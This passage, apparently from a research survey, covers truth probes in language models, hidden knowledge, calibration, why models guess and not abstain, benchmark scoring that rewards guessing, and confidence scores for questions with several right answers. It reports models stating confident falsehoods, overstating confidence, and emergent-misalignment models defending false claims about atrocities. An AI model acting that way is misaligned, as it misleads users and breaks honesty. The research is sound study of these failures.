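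Training Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these characters raised the probe's scores for the falsehoods they accept by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. The model had learned the role, since it answered questions in character about 98% of the time. The probe consistently scored the accepted falsehoods higher than the rejected ones, so role-play had some effect specific to the character, but too little to make the accepted falsehoods look true.

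After this training, the accepted falsehoods scored 0.43. Subtracting the 0.05 suggests they scored about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. Differences in wording or difficulty may explain some of this gap, but it is also what one would expect if the probe partly measures whether people have ever believed a claim.

Other kinds of training moved the internal signal further. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the signal for false statements about historical atrocities and their perpetrators rose by 0.28. When challenged, this model defended false statements 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing model. The truth direction also changed. Its cosine similarity to the old direction was about 0.58, where 1 means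 identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

Fine-tuning doesn't always disturb the direction so much. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction once, on Qwen3-32B, and applied it unchanged to 15 models in the study. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00, but it typically recognised only half of the true statements when the threshold was set to let through 1% of false ones.

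### Why learning to predict text might produce a truth direction

Levinstein and Herrmann criticized probes, but they thought it quite possible that a base model has a truth direction. Although the model learns only to predict text, it may predict better if it keeps track of what is true. They compared it to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies. They argued that experiments should determine whether models do keep track of truth.

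Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out one way a model could come to represent truth separately from likelihood. They start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

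In their simplified setting, each passage contains two facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are right, and otherwise random answers replace both. Consider a network that has memorised all the right answers and now has to predict Churchill's nationality. If it ignores the first fact, it must always hedge, giving "British" a probability of about ρ. If it checks the first fact, it can be certain of "British" after "Paris" and spread its bets after "Rome". When there are very many possible answers, checking reduces the average prediction error by

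saving = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

measured in bits. This is a full bit when half the passages are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smallest of these was enough in their experiments for networks to learn the distinction.

The check uses the stored facts. After "France", the network's vector contains its prediction, "Paris". If the next word is "Paris", it adds something close to the opposite of that prediction and the two mostly cancel, but if the next word is "Rome", both remain and the vector is longer. Layer normalisation then rescales every vector to a standard length. This magnifies what is left in the shorter vector, including the network's prediction for the next fact, so the network becomes more confident after a true statement than after a false one. Rescaling also puts true and false passages on opposite sides of a flat boundary, which a linear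 probe can find.

When 99% of passages were true, the networks memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. When every passage was true, no such direction appeared in the fully trained networks.

Llama 3 8B shows part of the predicted behaviour. The right answer to a factual prompt was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones, and adding the truth direction to the model's vectors tended to make it more likely again. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled "certainly false" appeared together in news articles about twice as often as expected by chance. But that label means an article presents the event as not having happened, which an accurate article can do.

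In this account, "truth" means the answer that was most frequent in training. The network compares the text with its own stored association, and it would do the same if that association were wrong. If most of the training text had called Sydney the capital of Australia, statements naming Canberra as the capital would fall on the false side of the truth direction. The theory therefore explains how a network can learn to represent something other than next-word likelihood, but it gives no reason to expect that representation to correct a popular error.

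### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe is most useful when it is right and the model's answer is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is Sting a police officer?" A language model gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, perhaps because the singer's band was called The Police. The probe gave "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct.

Some researchers had described such cases as lying. Liu and colleagues examined how often they occur in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with two options (SciQ) and claims written by volunteers or paid workers online (CREAK). They also tried a weighted average of the two sources:

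combined probability = λ × probe's probability + (1 − λ) × model's probability

| GPT-J's accuracy | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

In most disagreements, either the probe or the model had low confidence. Often the model was confidently wrong while the probe was nearly undecided, so the probe's advantage came largely from better calibration. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, so combining them could help. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors.

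The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model wasn't. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its replies scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, though the probe scored 1.7 points higher on BoolQ.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made a stricter comparison by asking how well a model can rank the possible answers to one question. They measured knowledge of a fact as

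K = pairs in which the right answer outranks the wrong one / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

The study defines a model as having hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activity gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. The study tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. It sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it wasn't among them.

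One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries. Ranking the answers by their probability gave a K of 3/8, and asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 5/8. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones, for a K of 1.

Averaged over the three models, the probe's K was 40% higher than the best output score's. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 samples and gave the official one a probability below 1%. This is good evidence that such probes measure more than likelihood. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe with the model's most likely answers as the right examples and less likely samples as the wrong ones, so a probe that had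 learned likelihood would have ranked these right answers last.

The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The best output score always came from asking the model to check an answer, so some of the knowledge missing from its replies is available without a probe. The practical benefit is small so far. Choosing whichever of the model's answers the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if those answers had always included the right one.

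A model may also form a sound judgement but fail to express it. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, then changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" or reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no". The models' verdicts became less reliable, with AUROC falling by 0.127 on average, and an ordinary probe did no better.

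To find what had changed, they compared the model's vectors for the same answer under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in a handful of directions, typically eight, and they removed these from the probe:

new w = w − the part of w that lies in those directions

The corrected probe lost only 0.024. It gave similar results in models with up to 32 billion parameters and on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Much of the apparent change of judgement was therefore a failure to follow the altered instruction. But with the negated question, the corrected probe had an AUROC of only 0.80, so it still scored a wrong answer above a right one in about a fifth of comparisons.

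## Why does a model guess instead of saying it does not know?

Probes of a model's internal activity can often detect a guess, but the model usually gives it as its answer anyway. Training on text does little to make a model decline to answer, and the tests that developers use to compare models mostly reward guessing. The harm from guessing depends partly on whether the model's confidence shows which answers are guesses.

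### What calibration means

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. Suppose it answers 100 questions, with 90% confidence in 50 of the answers and 60% in the other 50. If it is calibrated, about 45 answers in the first group and 30 in the second will be right, or 75 in all. A model that also gets 75 right but has 90% confidence in every answer is overconfident by 15 points. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, write the condition as

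P(answer is right | confidence is p) ≈ p, for every p from 0 to 1

Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. In the example, the first model has an error of 0 and the second an error of 15%.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence is no help in finding its wrong answers. If it is 75% confident in each of 100 answers and 75 are right, its calibration error is 0, but nobody can tell from its confidence which 25 are wrong. Calibration also doesn't stop a model from guessing. If a calibrated model answers questions when it is 60% confident, it will get 40% of those questions wrong.

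A base model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives that answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but less well after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training favour different probabilities. If option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%, a model trained to predict text does best by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Training that rewards right answers pushes A's probability towards 1, because always picking A earns the most reward, even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

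GPT-4 dates from 2023, and questions with four fixed options are a narrow test, but post-trained models also overstate their confidence when they give it as a number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) looked at the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Most of the models had calibration errors above 70%, and all answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. A calibration error that large means the model claimed high confidence in most of its wrong answers.

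### Why clean data still produces errors

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would hallucinate even if every sentence in its training text were true, because many facts follow no pattern. A model trained on enough words can usually spell a new one, but seeing a million birthdays would not help it predict another person's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

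The share of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how common such errors must be. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, of which 800 are about celebrities who come up repeatedly and 200 are about people who come up once. The singleton rate is then 20%. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, this rate also estimates the chance that the next such statement would be about someone who hasn't come up before. If users' questions follow the same pattern as the text, about 20% of them will be about people whose birthdays did not appear in it, and any date the model gives for them will be right about once in 365 tries.

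Facts that appear only once in the training data matter mainly because their number helps estimate how many facts never appear. A model can in principle memorise a birthday from one mention, but rare facts are harder to recall, which causes additional errors that the theory leaves out.

A base model guesses because it has learned to abstain only as often as writers do, and writers rarely abstain when they have the fact. The writer of an obituary knows the date, for example, so a model completing an obituary gives a date even when it lacks the right one. Adding "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't fix this, because people write it when they lack a fact themselves, and the facts they lack often differ from the ones a model lacks.

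For facts with no pattern at all, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. If the singleton rate is 20%, the error rate must be at least about 18% minus δ with 100 million examples, and at least about 8% minus δ with one million.

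The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model and its training text. It compares the total probability the model gives to all answers above a certain probability threshold with how often those answers occur in the text. δ should be small in a base model, because otherwise scaling those probabilities up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made that improvement already.

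The proof links a model's errors in writing answers to its errors in judging them. The model judges a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, and counts as accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/W, where W is the number of possible wrong answers. Apart from small corrections, its error rate when it writes is at least twice its error rate when it judges. If a birthday was not in its training data, the model treats all dates as equally likely, so it misjudges half the statements and nearly every date it writes is wrong. It judges spelling almost perfectly, so the proof allows for almost perfect spelling when it writes.

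### Limits of the statistical argument

The theory applies to models whose probabilities follow the text. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it predicts text very badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, therefore rejects the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are impossible to answer, but a model can decline those questions.

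The singleton rate also fails to predict some of the best-known errors. Models have long invented academic references, even though a paper's title appears on its author's website, in CVs and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues reply that the theory sets only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is a fair defence, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee few errors. Poor design can also cause errors. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens and not letters, while the related model R1 spelled the word out in its thinking and found one.

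The argument does not cover popular errors, because it assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the argument builds, a fact is whatever the documents contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia omits, but not if it repeated one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The theory therefore explains invented birthdays much better than imitative falsehoods.

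### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right and an error costs L points, a guess earns on average

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

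Abstaining earns 0, so guessing pays whenever p is above L/(1 + L).

| Cost of an error | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.0 | 90% |

When a test does not penalize wrong answers, a guess is worthwhile even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may score 5 or 6.

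Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA show how this can distort a ranking. For the results in the bottom two rows, Kalai and colleagues told the models to make their best guess because only right answers would earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
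| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the ordinary test, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini by accuracy alone, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its score rose by only 5.8 points, so roughly one in eleven of the extra guesses was right. Even when it was free to abstain, it was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

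Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for an error in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On the ordinary test, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy (from 49% to 42% for GPT-5), so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also improved the other three models' scores. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

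The safeguard also did better when errors carried no penalty, but the researchers had changed it for that case so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. That is a sensible way to use two attempts, though it doesn't show that abstaining no longer conflicts with accuracy. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely tell a chatbot how serious an error would be. Even if a model abstains well when users state a rule, it still has to judge the stakes when someone asks about a drug dose without giving one.

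### Is grading really to blame?

Leaderboards that rank models by accuracy reward guessing, but it is harder to show that this incentive causes models to guess. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions while accuracy dominated the leaderboards, so developers can evidently train models to abstain despite the incentive.

Models also guessed before leaderboards could have had much influence on them. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for lists such as 25 manga by an artist who doesn't exist. The Pythia models, a series of base models built for research, never abstained. Those with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, while larger ones, which repeated themselves less, invented over 30%. Requesting 25 items presses a model to produce something, but the statistical half of the argument does predict that base models will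 guess.

Ivgi and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions made things up more than their base versions. Accuracy scores may have played no part in this. If the example replies used in fine-tuning nearly always contain an answer, a model will learn to give one. Grading is probably a reason developers have been slow to remove the habit, rather than its source.

### How often current models guess

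Some leaderboards now penalise errors. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. The best models scored only slightly above 0 at launch. During 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 43.

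Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on that board, at 67%. Its net score implies that it answered about 24% of questions incorrectly, which leaves about 9% without a full answer. So it gave a wrong answer to nearly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. The best models had become much more knowledgeable in a year, but at least one of them still guessed most of the time when it didn't know the answer.

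Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% accuracy on a revised version of the test in late 2026. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and abstentions combined, so it measures how often a model abstains instead of answering wrongly, not its overall accuracy. By the same measure, GPT-5-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be about 25% and o4-mini's about 97%.

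A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by answering very few questions. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third on the revised test with a rate of 8%. The even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the earlier leaderboard, at 1%. Anyone choosing a model needs to see its hallucination rate alongside its accuracy.

### The familiar-name circuit

Researchers at Anthropic have traced part of the mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains from answering. They broke the network's activity down into features, which are patterns of activity that tend to go with a recognisable concept, and followed how the features strengthened or suppressed one another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the work, and the details are on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread site.

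Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" when the words weren't formatted as a conversation. When asked the same thing as an assistant, it replied that it couldn't find a record of any such sports figure. The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question, so Haiku refuses by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens these features. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features that suppress the "can't answer" features, so Haiku answers "Basketball".

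To test this, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and Haiku named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement fails when the name is familiar but the requested detail is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline, as it already did for the less famous researcher Josh Batson. Once the default refusal is off, the model guesses from associations, as it would to complete any other sentence. This may help explain why Cheang and colleagues found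 more errors from association for well-known subjects than for obscure ones.

The evidence comes from a few prompts and one model, and the account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions worked only at strengths far above normal activity. But in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) independently found directions in other models that mark whether the model recognises a name, and linked these directions to hallucination. The signal doesn't always reflect what a model has stored. In a later study on Transformer Circuits Thread, asking a model to play a child raised its "I don't know" activity on a question it could normally answer.

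### Does the wording give a guess away?

If a model does guess, a phrase such as "I think" could at least warn the user. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how often models use such phrases without being prompted to. They gave 142 factual questions from TriviaQA, MMLU and TruthfulQA to five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B, gpt-oss-120b, and Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. Each question had a clear version and an underspecified one. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

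Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but models hedged only about one answer in six. Discarding every hedged answer would therefore reduce the error rate only from about 44% to 40% among the remaining answers.

The underspecified questions tested guessing directly, because a model had to pick a chief to answer one. The models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of cases and answered the rest, and the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to the clear ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They stated what they were assuming or mentioned the missing information in only 27 of 471 answers.

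These figures probably make models look somewhat worse than they are in everyday use. The researchers told the models to answer concisely, which discourages hedging, and switched thinking off or set it to its lowest level. Fourteen of the questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models couldn't see. Some answers counted as "no hedge" did contain a mild warning, such as the word "likely". The share of wrong answers without a hedge also varied across the five models, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron.

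The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a similar weakness in leading chatbots in 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions for factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive political questions.

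The recurring faults often involved a missing warning. Some chatbots presented outdated figures or policies as current. Several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. Someone who asks about a benefit without saying where they live has left out information the answer depends on. Full Fact also found that chatbots gave inconsistent answers to the same question, so a person who asks once may not realize that the answer would have been different the next day. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often these faults occur.

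### Training for honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. One method, which Jenane and colleagues used as a comparison, has the model state a probability u that its answer is wrong and rewards it according to the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (u − e)²

Here e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If an answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, a model that states 0.4 scores 0.76 on average, and one that claims to be certain scores 0.60. The model therefore gets a higher average score by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

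Jenane and colleagues' own method trains a model against an estimated probability of error instead of a right-or-wrong label. To get this estimate, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the answers differed in meaning, and used questions with known answers to convert that spread into a probability. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, for stating an uncertainty close to the estimate. The model trained on trivia questions, and the mathematics problems tested it on an unfamiliar subject. AUROC here measures how well the stated uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones.

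| | Calibration error, trivia | AUROC, trivia | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0% | 0.52 | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Before training, reasoning step by step | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Reward based on the spread of answers | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

Before training, the model's stated uncertainty was almost useless for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training with either reward made it more useful for trivia. Only the second reward kept the stated uncertainty realistic on mathematics, and even there the model often stated more uncertainty about a right answer than a wrong one.

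The training added a warning but did not change the answers, so it did not reduce errors. For the model to abstain, somebody still has to choose a threshold, such as declining to answer whenever the chance of error is above 25%. The training target also depends on how much the model's answers vary, so a model that gives the same popular falsehood every time would learn to report it with high confidence.

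## Can confidence scores cope with several right answers?

Most confidence scores become less reliable when a question has several right answers, though few become useless. A confidence score is a number meant to show how likely a model's answer is to be right, and researchers often calculate it by checking whether the model keeps giving the same answer. When there are several right answers, a model that knows the subject well may give a different one each time and so get a low score. Underspecified questions can cause the opposite error, a score that is too high, because a model may settle on one reading and keep repeating its answer.

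### Five kinds of score

The simplest score is the probability the model gives to the text of its answer. It tends to be lower for longer answers, so researchers often use an average per token instead.

Agreement is the share of repeated samples, often 10 or 20 in total, that match a given answer, usually the one the model gives most often.

Semantic entropy uses the same samples but measures how widely the whole set is spread. Software groups the samples by meaning and then calculates

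semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...)

where each p is the share that belongs to one meaning. The result is 0 if every sample means the same thing and ln N if N answers are equally common. The shares can come from counting samples, or from adding up the probabilities the model gave them and rescaling the totals to sum to one.

The other two scores rely on the model's assessment of its answer. For stated confidence, the model is prompted to give a number, such as 0.85, along with its answer. For self-checking, the model is given the question and its answer in a new prompt, to classify the answer as true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True".

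Agreement and semantic entropy rely on a model repeating an answer it has learned and varying its answers when it hasn't learned one. Answer probability relies on much the same pattern, since a model repeats an answer when it gives that answer a high probability. This works fairly well on settled questions. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* compared three scores for Llama 3 8B on 200 factual questions. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence and 0.52 for token probability.

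Confidence scores based on consistency assume that a model's answers agree when they are right and vary when they are wrong. Popular errors are a known exception, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time. *Position*, a paper that calls most of these scores clustering algorithms, argues that they measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. Questions with several right answers are another exception, because the model's answers can vary even when all of them are correct.

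### Eighteen right answers out of twenty

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two questions, each with 20 sampled answers. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model answers acetaminophen 18 times. Asked for an over-the-counter drug to take for a headache, it answers acetaminophen six times and ibuprofen 12 times. The researchers count both drugs as right for the headache question, so the model is right 18 times out of 20 on each question. But the share of answers that agree with acetaminophen is 0.9 for the Tylenol question and only 0.3 for the headache question.

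The table below adds the semantic entropies, assuming that the two remaining samples share one wrong answer. The last column shows a hypothetical settled question on which the samples also split 6, 12 and 2, but only the answer given six times is right.

| | Active ingredient in Tylenol | Drug for a headache | Settled question, same split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that are right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
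| Agreement with acetaminophen, or with the one right answer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Agreement with the modal answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

For the headache drug, the entropy is −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.31 + 0.23 = 0.90. Measuring agreement with the most common answer reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

The last two columns show a more basic difficulty. The scores depend only on how the samples divide into groups, so they are the same in both columns, even though the model is right three times as often on one question as on the other. A user would want to know the total probability of the correct answers, which nobody can calculate without knowing which groups are right.

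### From one right answer to six

To measure the effect on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, administrative regions, rivers, languages and types of number. Each question has exactly one, two, four or six right answers. Every question follows the pattern "Name one X that satisfies Y", so the researchers could add right answers while keeping the wording almost the same, for example by widening the range of years in a question about an award. Ten experts checked the underlying facts, since a right answer missing from the benchmark's list would look wrong.

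These are the average results for LLaMA-3.1-70B, with every score on a scale from 0 to 100. Wang and colleagues converted each semantic entropy H into a confidence using the formula e^(−H).

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Semantic entropy, as confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
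| Self-checking | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement was close to accuracy when a question had one right answer, but almost 26 points below it when there were six. Self-checking and stated confidence changed much less, but both were too high throughout.

Self-checking was worse than agreement at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though judging a single proposed answer doesn't require choosing among alternatives. On questions with one right answer, agreement had an AUROC of 0.802 and self-checking 0.729. When the researchers mixed questions with all four answer counts, these fell to 0.753 and 0.667. Mixing lowers AUROC because a right answer to a six-answer question can score lower than a wrong answer to a one-answer question. Wang and colleagues say the best methods collapse on mixed questions, but that overstates agreement's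 loss of about 0.05.

Agreement fell more for larger models. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, it fell by 15.4 points for LLaMA-3.1-70B and by 5.6 points for the 8B version. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model has learned more of the right answers and so alternates among more. In support, they found that larger models gave a greater number of distinct answers with substantial probability. The 70B model's probabilities for the first token of its answer also became more spread out with more right answers, which makes sense if each right answer starts with a different name.

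Other evidence for this explanation is weaker. If alternating among known answers lowers agreement, agreement should be lowest on questions where the model knows the most answers. The correlation between agreement and the number of known answers was strongly negative for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, but only −0.055 for LLaMA-3.1-70B on six-answer questions. This may be partly because agreement is also low when a model spreads its guesses among many improbable answers, which this count leaves out.

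### Adding up the probabilities

Wang and colleagues' remedy starts from the sensible idea that if a model gives high probability to several answers, more than one may well be right, so the score should add their probabilities. In the headache example, adding 0.6 for ibuprofen to 0.3 for acetaminophen and ignoring the improbable answers gives 0.9, the same as for Tylenol.

On the mixed questions, the new score did slightly better than agreement for LLaMA-3.1-70B, with an AUROC of 0.767 compared with 0.753. On 500 questions from Natural Questions, an established test set that mostly expects one answer, it did slightly worse, at 0.756 compared with 0.780.

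One reason may be the way the method calculates the sum. It adds the probability of every sample, so an answer that turns up 12 times counts 12 times. Suppose each answer has only one wording and its probability matches its share of the samples. The two questions then score

Tylenol: 18 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 16.4

headache drug: 12 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 9.2

Dividing by 20 gives 0.82 and 0.46, the chances that two samples will give the same answer. Calculated this way, the remedy still largely measures agreement, and it still gives a lower score to a model that can produce two right answers than to one that can produce the only right answer.

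A greater risk is that the sum also includes wrong answers. If a model asked for the capital of Australia gave Sydney a probability of 0.6, Melbourne 0.3 and Canberra 0.1, its score would be the same 9.2. The method does well on MACE because a model without the right answer often spreads its guesses over many improbable answers, which add very little to the sum. It should do worst on common misconceptions, where wrong answers are also probable, but MACE wasn't designed to test those.

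### Too much doubt and too little

The questions in MACE are all clear, but *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) also tests underspecified ones. It uses 539 sets of three related questions so that differences in subject matter don't distort the comparison. Each set began with a question that had several right answers. For the multi-answer version, the researchers asked for just one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." For the settled version, they narrowed the question until only one chosen answer fitted. For the underspecified version, they replaced key details in the settled question with vague expressions, so that a good reply would have to ask what the user meant. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked every one, editing or rejecting the poor ones.

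The study tested 16 scores on five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. It used a measure called the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much accuracy improves as one discards answers in order of confidence, starting with the least confident. A ratio of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means discarding all the wrong answers first. These are the averages across the five models for four of the scores:

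| | Settled | Multi-answer | Settled and underspecified | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Agreement | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all 16 scores did worse on multi-answer questions than on settled ones. If N right answers are equally probable, each has a probability of 1/N, so the measured uncertainty of a right answer rises to ln N even when the model knows all of them, which makes right answers look more like mistakes. But four of the 16 scores did slightly better on multi-answer questions for Llama 3.1 8B, and seven did for Qwen 2.5 14B.

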